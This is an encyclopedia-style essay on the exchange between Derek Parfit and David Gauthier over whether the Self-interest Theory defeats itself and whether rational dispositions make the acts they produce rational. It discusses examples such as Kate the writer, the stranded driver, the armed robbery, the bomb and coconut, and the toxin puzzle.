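# Gauthier and Parfit on self-defeating theories and rational dispositions

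## What it means for a theory of rationality to defeat itself

Theories of practical rationality are about what people have most reason to do. According to one of the oldest, it is rational for each person to do whatever will be best for himself. A familiar complaint is that people who live by this theory do worse, by its own measure, than people who don't. Those who pursue only their own happiness often fail to find it, and nobody wants to make an agreement with someone who will break it as soon as he would benefit. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier disagreed about what follows from facts like these. Both accepted that it can be rational to make oneself into someone who will sometimes act against his own interests. Gauthier concluded that such a person's acts are rational too, while Parfit thought they may still be irrational.

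Parfit, a fellow of All Souls College, Oxford, wrote mainly about reasons, personal identity and what people owe to future generations. Gauthier, a Canadian who taught at Toronto and then at Pittsburgh, spent about twenty years on a contractarian theory of morality, which grounds moral rules in agreements that benefit everyone.

The exchange began with Gauthier's article "Reason and Maximization" (1975), which argued that to act rationally we must act morally. Parfit attacked this argument in an unpublished paper and then in his first book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Gauthier published the fullest statement of his theory, *Morals by Agreement*, in 1986, but he was already completing it when he gave the lectures printed as *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983).

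After that, the publication dates are an unreliable guide to when the works were written. Gauthier's direct answer to Parfit, the chapter "Rationality and the Rational Aim", appeared in *Reading Parfit* (1997), edited by Jonathan Dancy. A reviewer complained, in *Review of Dancy*, that the book's essays had been finished five or six years before it came out. So Gauthier probably wrote the chapter before his article *Assure and Threaten* (1994), even though the article was published three years earlier. Parfit's rejoinder, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, was published in 2001 but dates from 1994, and Parfit apologises in a note for not taking Gauthier's most recent work into account.

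### The Self-interest Theory

Parfit calls the theory at issue the Self-interest Theory, or S. He builds it up from six claims:

- S1: For each person there is one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him.
- S2: What each person has most reason to do is whatever would be best for himself.
- S3: Anyone who does what he believes will be worse for himself is acting irrationally.
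- S4: Where the effects of an act are risky, the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit.
- S5: The supremely rational desire is that one's own life go as well as possible.
- S6: The supremely rational disposition is that of someone who is never self-denying.

S2 concerns what would in fact be best for a person, while S3 concerns what he believes would be best. S4 uses expected benefit, calculated in the usual way. If an act has a nine in ten chance of bringing a benefit B and a one in ten chance of causing the agent a loss of 2B, its expected benefit is 9/10 of B minus 2/10 of B, or 7/10 of B.

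Parfit calls someone "never self-denying" if he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Such a person need not be selfish. He may love his family, get most of his happiness from theirs, and help them without thinking of his own advantage, but he won't help them when he believes that doing so would, on balance, leave him worse off.

S also leaves open what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is happiness. Desire-fulfilment theorists say it is getting what one wants over one's life as a whole, and objective list theorists say some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit takes no side because he thinks the problem for S arises on all of these accounts.

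Much of his defence of S depends on a distinction between two sorts of aim. Every theory of rationality gives people the *formal* aim of being rational and acting rationally. Theories differ in their *substantive* aims. The substantive aim of S, stated in S1, is that one's life go well. This aim does not include being rational, except on accounts of well-being that count rationality among the good things in a life.

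S6 ranks being never self-denying as the most rational disposition, but it doesn't tell anyone to become never self-denying. Whether someone should acquire or keep a disposition is a question about what he should do, so it falls under S2 and S3. People can change their own motives, within limits, by forming habits, changing jobs, reading certain books or having children. Suppose a man knows that he would be better off if he were sometimes self-denying, and that he could become so. By S2 he has most reason to make this change, and by S3 it would be irrational of him not to. S therefore implies that he should get rid of the disposition it ranks as most rational, and Parfit sees no contradiction in this.

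### Two people whom S makes worse off

A theory is *indirectly self-defeating* for an individual, in Parfit's terminology, when he would achieve the aims it gives him worse, on the whole, if he tried to achieve them. The definition is relative to people and periods, so S might defeat itself for one person and not for another. (Parfit thinks that consequentialism, the moral theory on which outcomes should be as good as possible, is probably self-defeating in a similar way when everyone tries to follow it.)

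The harm can come about in two ways. In the first, someone tries to do what is best for himself and fails, like the thief who steals whenever he thinks he won't be caught and is often wrong. Parfit sets these cases aside because the fault lies with the thief. He grants that a theory might be criticized for being too hard to follow, but says that S isn't too hard.

Robert Adams questions Parfit's view that such cases are uninteresting. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), his critical notice of Parfit's book, he says that most of us find it difficult to know what will be best for us, beyond the obvious, so some moral code might guide people to their own good more reliably than their own judgment does. A defender of S can reply that its followers should then adopt the code as a means, but people might be psychologically unable to believe, when it counts, that the code is the better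 guide. If there is reason to think we are like that, Adams says, it is a potentially serious criticism of S. Others agree with Parfit. Fullhart's *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (2023) leaves out indirect self-defeat partly because it can arise merely from limited information.

Parfit is interested in cases where a person makes no mistakes. The person never does what would be worse for him, but the disposition that keeps him from doing so makes him worse off.

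Parfit's first example is Kate, a writer. Her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and because she cares so much, she finds her work rewarding. But she works so hard that she collapses from exhaustion and is very depressed for a while. Kate is a hedonist about well-being. She believes, correctly, that if she worked less hard, she would be happier but her books would be slightly worse. So whenever she overworks, she does what she believes is worse for her.

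Parfit supposes that Kate cannot keep the same passion for her books and work shorter hours, though that would suit her best. She would reliably work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her, which would be worse than the depressions. So the happiest life open to her is one in which she sometimes acts against her own happiness.

Someone who accepts the desire-fulfilment account could deny that Kate's overwork is worse for her, since it satisfies her strongest desire. Parfit therefore adds a case that doesn't depend on hedonism. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a great reward if she takes him home. He has no money with him, so he has to promise to pay on arrival. He is also *transparent*, meaning that he cannot deceive others, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives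 him away. And he knows that he is never self-denying.

Once he is home, he will already have had the ride, so paying will only make him worse off. He knows he never does what will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The stranger can tell this from his face. She drives off, and he spends the night in the desert. If he had been *trustworthy*, disposed to keep his promises even when keeping them is worse for him, she would have taken him home. He would have had to pay the reward, but he would still have been better off than he is in the desert.

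Parfit argues that the man can't simply decide, there and then, to keep his promise, even though making that decision would be better for him and a never self-denying man does what is better for him. Nobody can decide to do something that he knows he will not do, and this man knows that he won't pay when the time comes, because paying will then be worse for him. If he *can* decide to pay, he must believe that he will have stopped being never self-denying by the time he gets home. Assuming he would believe this only if it were true, he gets his ride by being something other than never self-denying, which is what the example was meant to show.

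Parfit stipulates that the man is perfectly transparent. The example needs some assumption like this, because a good liar would get the ride and keep the money. Kate's case doesn't, since it doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks of her. In Fullhart's example, which is closer to most people's experience, purely self-interested people cannot have close friendships, which are among the things that make a life go well. Parfit thinks that never being self-denying is probably bad for most people during most of their lives.

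### Why Parfit thinks that S survives

Parfit denies that S condemns itself by being so often bad for the people who live by it. He thinks a theory fails in its own terms if the bad effects come from people doing what it tells them to do, or from their having a disposition that it tells them to have. (By what a theory "tells" people to do, he means what its claims imply they should do.) S tells Kate and the stranded driver to avoid being never self-denying if they can.

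Still, believing S may be the reason people are never self-denying. They think it irrational to act against their interests, so they never do, and they are worse off as a result. Their belief in S then seems to be what harms them. Parfit's answer depends on how much these people can change.

Some people could change their disposition and still believe S. For example, they could come to love something more than their own welfare and still regard the resulting sacrifices as irrational. If they don't change, they are failing to do what they should according to S, and S is no more to blame than a doctor whose patient dies after ignoring his advice to move to a healthier climate.

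Others cannot become disposed to do what they believe to be irrational unless they first change their minds about rationality. For them, S implies that they should come to believe a different theory, perhaps one on which keeping a promise is rational even when doing so is worse for them. This would be hard. Parfit imagines them hiring hypnotists, who would also have to erase the memory of the treatment, because people seldom keep a belief once they learn that they paid to have it. If everyone were in this position, S would be *self-effacing*. It would imply that everyone should believe some other theory, and in the end nobody would believe S.

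Parfit distinguishes this self-effacement from self-defeat. S defeats itself when people make their lives go worse by trying to make them go well. When S effaces itself, people follow it, change their beliefs, and live better lives as a result. Living better is the only aim S gives them, and it does not require them to believe S. Self-effacement also does not show that S is false, since S is a theory about what to do, and having true beliefs, even about rationality, may be bad for people. Parfit concedes that the truth about rationality would then be "depressingly convoluted". He says it is natural to hope for something simpler, but we cannot assume that we will get it.

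The people in the hardest group can change neither their beliefs nor their dispositions. They believe S, which makes them never self-denying, and they are worse off for it. Parfit returns to them some thirty pages later with a thought experiment. Suppose that Satan knows which theory of rationality is best and perversely arranges that anyone who believes it does badly by its standards. This would make it unfortunate to believe the best theory, but it would not show that some other theory was better. So if believing a theory has bad effects in that theory's terms, this proves nothing by itself, and we have to ask why it has them. If the bad effects came from people following the theory, that might refute it. With S, they come from a disposition and a belief that, according to S, people should give up if they can. Parfit only suggests that such cases cast no doubt on S.

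Later in the book, Parfit argues at length that S should be rejected, but he holds that this kind of self-defeat is not the reason.

### Adams's doubt

Adams agreed that S is wrong, but he thought Parfit's criticism of it here was too mild. He observed that S, strictly speaking, consists of statements about what is rational rather than instructions, and that these statements cover desires and dispositions as well as acts. Together they imply that the most rational person would both have the never self-denying disposition and be trying to get rid of it.

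Adams then considers people who try to lose the never self-denying disposition, as they should according to S, but cannot. By S's standards, their acts are rational and their disposition is the supremely rational one. They are as rational as they could be, and precisely because of this their lives go worse than they might have gone. If it counts against a theory that people achieve its aims less well by meeting its standards, this case should count heavily against S. Adams expects Parfit to reply that only the consequences of the *acts* a theory commends are relevant, but thinks this reply "deserves to be controversial" because we also assess the rationality of desires and dispositions.

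A person who accepts S because he wants to be rational learns that he should try to rid himself of the disposition that S ranks highest. That might well weaken his wish to be rational. Parfit's reply to a similar worry in the book may help here. Someone who clings to a rock to escape death values the clinging only as a means, yet it matters to him a great deal. Being rational could matter in the same way. That seems a fair answer about acts, which do serve the aim, but it is less comforting about the disposition in S6, which for these people doesn't serve the aim at all.

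Adams's argument depends mostly on S6, and a defender of S might wonder whether the theory needs it. Parfit includes the claim because a never self-denying person never acts against the supremely rational desire. The defender could instead say that the most rational disposition is whichever one makes a person's life go best. Adams's unlucky people would then no longer count as supremely rational, and his objection would no longer apply. Gauthier defines rational dispositions in this way, and then judges acts by them.

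### Gauthier's starting point

Gauthier came to the subject from game theory, where the problem arises between people. Fullhart gives the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police hold Andy and Betty in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If each informs on the other, both serve seven. If only one informs, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever Betty does, Andy gets a shorter sentence by informing (nothing instead of one year, or seven years instead of ten), and the same holds for her. So if both follow S, they serve seven years each instead of one. Here the harm comes directly from what they do. Parfit doesn't think this refutes S either, because S is a theory about individual rationality and doesn't guarantee a good result if everyone follows it. Adams compares the believer in S to an investment adviser, whose advice may be sound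 even though it would work less well if all her competitors took it. Gauthier drew a different conclusion in his 1983 lectures. He argued that egoism works for someone choosing in a fixed environment, such as a buyer facing known prices. But among people who are adjusting to each other's choices, egoists fall further short of their own objectives than some non-egoists do. Gauthier took this as a sign that "something is amiss in our account of practical rationality."

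His remedy was *constrained maximization*. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would benefit him more. Gauthier measured benefit by a person's considered preferences, but Parfit thinks that for this argument we can treat him as starting from self-interest. As Parfit reconstructs it, the argument in *Morals by Agreement* relies on people being *translucent*, unable to deceive others reliably about their intentions. Others will often see through someone who means to break his word when it suits him, and will leave him out of their agreements. They will include the constrained maximizer, who over his life gains more from these agreements than he loses by keeping them. If this is right, it shows that the disposition is a good one to have. It doesn't yet show that it is rational to keep a particular promise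 when the other side has already done its part and breaking it would go unnoticed. Keeping it would then be worse for the agent, and so irrational by S3. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping it is still rational, without relying on the old claim that honesty is always in one's interest. For that he needs a further premise, the *carry-over claim*, that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

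## Parfit's case that a rational disposition can produce irrational acts

According to S, many people should make themselves disposed to do things that S counts as irrational. Parfit asks whether this gives us a reason to reject S, even if S doesn't fail in its own terms. It would if the carry-over claim were true, because S would then be wrong to count these acts as irrational. He discusses a version of the claim about motives, a term he uses for both desires and dispositions. According to this version, which he calls G1, if it is rational for someone to give himself a motive, and would be irrational for him to get rid of it, then he cannot be irrational in acting on it. The second condition excludes motives that were once worth acquiring but have since become a burden.

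### The father and the robber

Parfit tests G1 with a story he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about threats and bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless the owner opens his safe and hands over the gold inside within five minutes.

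If the father hands over the gold, the robber will know that the family can give the police the make and number of his car, so he may well kill them all before he leaves. If the father refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. But the father has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more.

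Threats are now useless, and the robber can only run. He also has less reason to kill the father, who no longer seems likely to write down his license plate number. The father might hurt himself or his children before the police arrive, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he faced before.

Parfit thinks that on any plausible theory it is rational for the father to take the drug. It would also be irrational for the father to bring himself back to his senses while the robber is in the house. His drugged state therefore meets both of G1's conditions, but his acts in that state are very irrational. Parfit concludes that G1 is false and calls this a case of *rational irrationality*. The case also supports S more directly, because if any plausible theory can imply that someone should make himself act irrationally, this implication is no special fault in S.

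G1 covers every motive, so a single exception refutes it. But a defender of the carry-over claim could give up G1 and keep something narrower. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, argues that Gauthier can agree with Parfit about the robbery. On Darwall's reading, Gauthier is interested in dispositions to choose according to some principle, such as keeping agreements with others who will keep theirs, and the drugged father isn't following any recognizable principle of conduct. Darwall describes the drug as causing random behaviour, which is not quite how Parfit tells the story. Parfit's father does offer a reason for his request, though it is a reason for the opposite. Still, he barely deliberates, and one might doubt that he is acting irrationally at all, as opposed to having lost for a while the ability to act for reasons. (Gauthier himself did not use this way out, and called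 the father's acts rational.)

### Kate's defence

Nobody could have this doubt about Kate, the writer who works until she collapses, because her overwork is voluntary. She believes S, so she thinks her overwork is irrational, but she does it anyway because she cares more about her books than about her own happiness. In Parfit's defence of her, Kate admits that her *act* is irrational but denies that *she* is, because she acts on motives that it would be irrational for her to change. She regards the occasional irrational act as "a price worth paying" for her passion. Parfit avoids arguing that she can't be acting irrationally since it would be irrational for her to lose her desire to write good books, because that argument depends on G1.

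An obvious objection is that Kate could keep her passion and just stop work earlier. She agrees that she could, but says that she *would* do so only if she cared much less about her books. Her reply assumes psychological determinism, the view that our desires and dispositions always cause our acts. On this view, Kate's actual motives make it causally impossible for her to stop earlier. But "ought" implies "can", so if she can't stop, S seems to be wrong to say that she ought to and that her overwork is irrational.

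Parfit answers that "can" has more than one sense. When we say that someone could not have acted differently, we might mean that this was impossible given his actual desires and dispositions, or that it would have been impossible whatever they had been. Parfit thinks that only the second kind of impossibility shows that the claim "he ought to have acted differently" is false. Otherwise determinists would have to conclude that nobody ever acts wrongly or irrationally, since every such act is caused by the agent's motives at the time. Only Kate's own motives keep her at her desk, so in the relevant sense she can leave it. Parfit makes no claim about whether free will requires a different sense of "can". In his later reply to Gauthier, he uses the same point to deny that an act becomes rational because the agent's disposition was too strong to overcome.

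If determinism is false, Kate might be able to stop by an effort of will. In that case, Parfit has her concede that she is irrational, but only in a very weak sense, because it would be very hard for her to stop and irrational for her to change her desires to make it easier. He compares her to someone who is intensely thirsty and has a glass of iced water. This person has a reason not to spill the water and a reason to drink it slowly, which would be more enjoyable, but he will find the second much harder to act on.

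A more serious version of the objection is that S requires the impossible. If Kate keeps her passion, she will sometimes overwork, which is irrational according to S, but getting rid of the passion would also be irrational. So she cannot always avoid acting irrationally, whatever her motives. Parfit replies that, on any plausible theory, the father is in the same position. It would be irrational for him not to take the drug, and if he takes it he will act irrationally. This reply again depends on counting what he does under the drug as irrational action. A critic who thinks the drug suspends the father's agency could say that he avoids acting irrationally by taking it.

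Parfit also discusses the parallel problem for consequentialism. Suppose that someone can save either of two lives but not both. A principle that always condemns failing to save a life would demand the impossible of him, whatever his motives. In cases like Kate's, the impossibility arises because no one can have the best motives and also always perform the best acts. Parfit suggests that the fault may then lie in the world and not in the theory. For anyone who disagrees, he offers a revised consequentialism that condemns a harmful act only if the agent could have avoided it without making the outcome worse in some other way. He thinks that the revision would make little difference. The same seems true of S, which could still condemn many of Kate's late nights if revised in this way, because she could have gone home on some of them without caring any less about her books.

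### Useful beliefs about promises

Kate thinks she is acting irrationally, but the argument that Parfit attacks next is about people who have come to think it is rational to do what is worse for them. It starts from agreements in which each person promises to do something if the others make similar promises. Like the stranded driver, anyone known to be never self-denying will miss out, so it seems he would do better to become trustworthy.

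Parfit points out that he would do better still to *appear* trustworthy and break some of his promises in secret. To give the argument its best chance, he supposes that cheap and accurate lie detectors have made everyone transparent. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Among transparent people, it is better for each person to be trustworthy. So, according to S, each should make himself trustworthy.
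2. Nobody can become trustworthy without believing that it is rational to keep promises at a known cost to himself. Call this belief B.
3. So, according to S, each person should make himself believe B.
4. This supports B. It really is rational to keep such promises.

If the argument worked for promises, it could be extended to many other acts that people think morally required. It would show that moral reasons are stronger than reasons of self-interest, and so solve what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the profoundest problem of Ethics". Parfit is willing to grant the first three steps, but he rejects the fourth.

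His first objection is a dilemma that leaves B either false or unsupported by S. The two are incompatible, because according to S it is irrational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for oneself. If S is true, then B is false. If S is false, B might be true, but S cannot support it, because a false theory cannot support anything. Parfit says that the objection works equally well for people who prefer to call theories of rationality "better" or "worse" rather than "true" or "false". In an endnote to the 1984 book, he thanks the philosopher Shelly Kagan for suggesting objections at this point. In his later reply to Gauthier, he credits Kagan with the dilemma, which Kagan had put to him in a letter.

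Anyone who believes B must believe that S is false. So if he thinks that S's advice supports B, Parfit says, he must be assuming G3, the claim that if a false theory of rationality implies that people should make themselves hold some belief, this fact supports the belief. But if one false theory implied that we should make ourselves believe that the Earth is flat, and another that the Moon is blue, this would not support either belief.

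Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, thinks the dilemma fails against Gauthier. Dean notes that ordinary maximization and constrained maximization give the same advice to someone choosing in a fixed environment, where nobody else is adjusting to what he does. A person might choose his policy for dealing with others in such a setting, before he deals with them, so S could be right about that choice even if constrained maximization is the correct theory overall. This seems to answer the claim that a false theory supports nothing, since the advice would come from a true part of S. Darwall also thinks Gauthier can escape the dilemma. In his view, it is sound if Gauthier argues that a person who follows the ordinary theory would choose to become a constrained maximizer, but not if Gauthier starts by claiming that the disposition is itself rational.

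If Dean is right, S correctly implies that it is rational to adopt a policy of keeping promises, or to believe B, but it doesn't follow that B is true. Parfit imagines a man who is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to make him believe that he is healthy. The man has a good reason to want this belief, but it is false. Parfit later described this as a difference between practical reasons for having a belief, which come from the good it would do us, and epistemic reasons, which bear on whether it is true. To get from the usefulness of B to its truth, the argument needs a premise like the one Parfit calls G2: if it is rational for a person to make himself believe that an act is rational, then the act *is* rational. The example of the sick man doesn't refute G2, because G2 covers only beliefs about rationality, and someone might think that these are special. Parfit therefore looks for a counterexample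 among beliefs of that kind.

### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit's example involves threats, which he distinguishes from warnings. If I say that I will do something unless you do as I ask, this is a warning if my doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for us both. A never self-denying person doesn't carry out threats, so if he is transparent, nobody need fear them. He would do better to become a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out his threats. He could then protect himself from aggressors, but he could also demand the largest share of whatever he helps to produce, or even enslave people by threatening to destroy them along with himself. The best protection is to be a *threat-ignorer*, who ignores threats whatever the consequences. A threat-fulfiller won't threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, because he knows that he would have to carry out the threat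 and suffer for it.

In the case called My Slavery, two people share a desert island. Both are transparent and never self-denying until one becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to explode it. He has to leave his slave with a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. Killing the threat-fulfiller wouldn't help the slave, because the bomb will go off unless its owner regularly dials a secret number.

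The slave could free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer and letting this show. The master might threaten him again, but the risk is small because this would clearly be worse for the master. The slave is almost certain to escape his wretched life, so according to S it is rational for him to make the change. Parfit also supposes that the slave cannot make this change without coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. So it is rational for the slave to acquire this belief as well, and he does.

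In the sequel, How I End My Slavery, the master by bad luck forgets for a moment that his former slave has become a threat-ignorer. He wants a coconut that the other man has just picked, and out of habit he threatens to blow them both up unless he gets it. The former slave knows that the master will carry out the threat. But he believes that it is rational to ignore threats even when this will be worse for him, so he keeps the coconut, and both of them die.

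Parfit is willing to say that this man is not irrational, or that he is "rationally irrational", but he denies that the refusal is rational. The man knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for no one. Yet it was rational for him to make himself believe that such refusals are rational. If Parfit is right, G2 is false, and the argument about promises lacks a premise it needs.

In an endnote, Parfit considers a way to save G2. S recommended the belief about threats only because it would probably be good for the man to have it. Once the master has made the threat, the belief is about to kill him, and S implies that he should drop it. So one could say that an act is rational only for as long as S recommends believing that it is, and the island would no longer be a counterexample. But this would ruin the argument about promises. S recommends believing B because people who lack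 the belief are left out of agreements. When the time comes to keep a promise at a cost that nothing will repay, S implies that the person should drop B too. (Gauthier later faced a similar difficulty about dispositions that have turned out badly.)

The man with the coconut is a better test of the carry-over claim than the drugged father. He is sane, understands his situation, and acts on a general principle that he accepts, so Gauthier can't dismiss the case by saying that he follows no principle. Parfit later gave a further reason for changing the man's beliefs as well as his disposition. Without the new belief, the man would be doing what he himself thought irrational, and that might seem enough to make his act irrational. Darwall notes that Gauthier also rejects G2, but does so because some people reason badly. For example, it may be rational for a wishful thinker to follow a rule that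 corrects for his excessive hopes, though the rule will sometimes lead him to the wrong act. Gauthier's own principle applies only to fully rational agents, but Darwall thinks the island case bears on it too, since the case doesn't depend in any simple way on a weakness in the agent.

But the case works only if we agree that the refusal is irrational, and someone committed to the carry-over claim can deny this. Parfit's verdict doesn't presuppose S, though. A theory that gave equal weight to everyone's interests would also condemn the refusal, which kills two people over a coconut. The verdict does assume that the slave's life was worth living. If he gave up the coconut, the master might start threatening him again, and if slavery were worse than death, he could reasonably prefer to be blown up.

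The case's implications for promises are less clear. Keeping a promise usually benefits someone, whereas ignoring the master's threat benefited no one. Parfit accepts that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for oneself. He also notes that if everyone becomes trustworthy, they can all end up better off than when they were never self-denying. Merely ignoring threats cannot make anyone better off than they were then, and only saves people from losing to threat-fulfillers. He thinks this explains why people regard trustworthiness, but not ignoring threats, as a moral requirement. A defence of promise-keeping based on this difference would have to appeal to the good that promises do for other people, because the agent's own interests give him the same sort of reason to acquire either disposition.

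## Gauthier's reply: judge the act by the disposition that best serves the aim

Parfit judges the refusal of the coconut by its effects: it kills two people and helps no one. Gauthier thinks we should judge an act by the disposition behind it. In "Rationality and the Rational Aim" he keeps the aim that S gives each person, that his own life go as well as possible, but applies it to dispositions instead of acts. According to the definition Parfit quotes from the chapter, a disposition is rational if, "among those humanly possible", having it will make one's life go as well as having any other. An act is rational if it expresses such a disposition. This builds the carry-over claim into the theory. It also makes S3 false, since an act can be rational even though the agent believes it will be worse for him.

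Unlike S6, this definition doesn't rank one disposition as best for everyone. Gauthier says that the best disposition for a person may depend on his circumstances. Parfit points out that this fits badly with the words "humanly possible". Some excellent liars would do best by appearing trustworthy while remaining never self-denying. If their disposition sets the standard, trustworthiness is irrational even for someone who blushes whenever he lies. Gauthier would do better to say "possible for the person concerned", but then he has to explain why good liars should keep their promises. In the chapter, Gauthier no longer claims that we cannot deceive others. He says that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely can be expected to outweigh what one loses by keeping promises that one could have made insincerely. Parfit asks what those benefits are if the insincerity would have worked. Peace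 of mind and a good conscience seem too little to him, and he thinks Gauthier's argument still depends on people being unable to count on deceiving others.

### Rationality as a curse

Gauthier's chief complaint about S, as Parfit reports it, is that S can make it a curse to be rational. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* illustrates this with an example adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. He doesn't care about his neighbour, and he is a poor liar. Once his own crops are in, helping would mean work for him with no benefit. Both men know this, so each harvests alone.

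Gauthier thinks that being rational, unlike lacking skill, doesn't limit what a person can do. He therefore rejects the defence that the farmer has still done as well as a rational person in his position could. A rational person chooses among the acts open to him on the basis of his reasons. Gauthier finds it "surprising and troubling" that, if those reasons come from the person's aim, acting on them successfully should leave him further from it. In his chapter in *Reading Parfit*, Gauthier says that if Parfit were right, he himself would rationally try to escape his own rationality by adopting irrational dispositions. He suggests that the curse may be Parfit's theory rather than rationality.

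Parfit replies, as in his book, that S also recommends the useful dispositions. Someone who follows this advice and becomes trustworthy keeps the same promises as a follower of Gauthier and gets the same benefits. The theories disagree only about whether he is rational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for him.

Gauthier may have missed this because of how he compares theories. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, attributes to him the view that the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. People who can change their dispositions, like Kate, cannot obey S on every occasion. Parfit notes that S then supports becoming trustworthy, because that is better for them. This is easy to miss when comparing theories by what would happen if we obeyed them, since it is natural to assume that people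 who obeyed S would always do what is best for themselves and so would never be trustworthy.

Parfit also doubts that avoiding a curse is a merit in a theory. Gauthier concedes that being *cognitively* rational, or reasoning well about what is true, could be a curse, because someone might reward people for reasoning badly. He says no theory could avoid this. Parfit answers that a theory could easily avoid it by defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning is in our interests. Nobody should accept that definition, because crazy reasoning doesn't become rational when it benefits us. If avoiding the curse in this way is no merit in a theory of belief, it is unclear why it would be one in a theory of action.

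### Truth and success

Gauthier thinks a difference between beliefs and acts answers this question. He argues for this in *Assure and Threaten*, where he writes more about ways of deliberating than about dispositions, though the underlying idea is the same as in the chapter. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes this shift as part of Gauthier's larger move away from the language of utility and maximization in the 1990s.

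Gauthier says that the standard for beliefs is truth. We form beliefs by methods that are meant to reach the truth but sometimes fail, and a belief is rational if good methods support it. A person might be better off with a belief that these methods don't support, but the belief would still be irrational. Gauthier imagines an objector, who he says "might be Derek Parfit", treating action in the same way. On this view, an act is *successful* if, when the agent performs it, it is part of a life that goes as well as possible for him. Rational deliberation aims at success, as rational inquiry aims at truth. A person may be better off deliberating in some other way, but that deliberation would be irrational.

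Gauthier sees no reason to accept the parallel. Truth doesn't depend on anyone's aims, but success is worth having only because the agent aims for his life to go well. So we should ask directly which way of deliberating best serves that aim, counting all its effects, including both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. If the farmer deliberates in a way that will lead him to return help, he can honestly assure his neighbour that he will, which someone who looks only for successful acts cannot do. His way of deliberating is therefore rational, and so is helping, though he knows that it won't be successful. Gauthier accepts that there is a truth about which acts are rational, but he thinks we find it by asking first which ways of deliberating serve the agent's aim, and then which acts they support.

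This is probably Gauthier's best argument, and Parfit doesn't discuss it in his rejoinder, but it shows less than it might seem to. Gauthier admits that the objector's position is consistent. He claims only to have an alternative on which deliberation is not self-defeating, and says that it is surely a mistake to accept self-defeat when we can avoid it. But Parfit had argued at length that this sort of self-defeat is no fault in a theory. A defender of S could also say that acts have their own standard, stated in S2, namely what would in fact be best for the agent. Gauthier's definition of success comes close to stating this standard. He has to show that it is the wrong standard for judging acts, not just that deliberating by it can be bad for the agent, which both sides already accept.

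### The toxin puzzle

Gauthier also argues from what a rational person can intend. To give a sincere assurance, the farmer must intend to help and believe that he will. If he expects to be rational and to have sufficient reason *not* to help, he believes that he won't help, so he cannot give it sincerely. The objector might suggest that the reasons for helping outweigh the reasons against it today, but will no longer do so at the neighbour's harvest. Gauthier answers that the farmer would foresee this change, so he still could not give a sincere assurance.

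Gauthier applies the same reasoning to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay a million dollars into a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes then that she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but have no lasting effects. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, so she has little hope of fooling him. By eight o'clock, whether she has been paid is already settled, so drinking the toxin can't affect it.

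Kavka thought it could not be rational for her to drink the toxin, but Gauthier thinks it is. He imagines her being tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. If this would convince the scholar, she should accept a wretched night as well as a day's illness to get the money. Simply making up her mind to drink would be better still, because it would get her the same money without the wretched night. The objector can agree that she should make up her mind to drink if she can, but he says she should not drink when morning comes. Gauthier replies that if she accepts this, she cannot make up her mind to drink, and her own rationality has cost her a million dollars. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". In his view, her reason for drinking comes from her reason for forming the intention.

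The couch example shows that getting the money is worth a day's illness. It doesn't show that drinking is rational for someone who is free to refuse, because a person tied to a couch has nothing to decide in the morning. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) also questions the step from rationally forming an intention to rationally carrying it out, criticizing both Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who defended a similar view.

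Parfit accepts something close to the premise about intention. His stranded driver couldn't decide to pay because he knew that he wouldn't. But Parfit thinks we can sometimes become disposed to do what we think irrational, as in the case of the drugged father. He grants that this may often be impossible, or possible only with drugs or hypnosis, and he finds that fairly plausible for promises. People who couldn't otherwise become trustworthy would then do better to believe Gauthier's theory. But believing it might be difficult too. When Gauthier wrote about nuclear deterrence, he conceded that retaliation could be pointless and suicidal, and it is hard to persuade oneself that such an act is rational just because it would be useful to think so.

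### The demon

Parfit says that Gauthier's theory wouldn't be true just because we could all come to believe it and would benefit from doing so. He thinks Gauthier concedes this when he imagines a demon who rewards people for various beliefs about rationality, and says that it would then be "rational to hold false beliefs about rationality". Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that no act is rational unless the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Even without a demon, one belief about rationality might be good for some people and a contradictory belief good for others, and they can't both be true. If Gauthier claims only that his theory is useful to believe, he has to give up his main aim of showing that acting morally is rational, because he would have shown only that this is a useful illusion.

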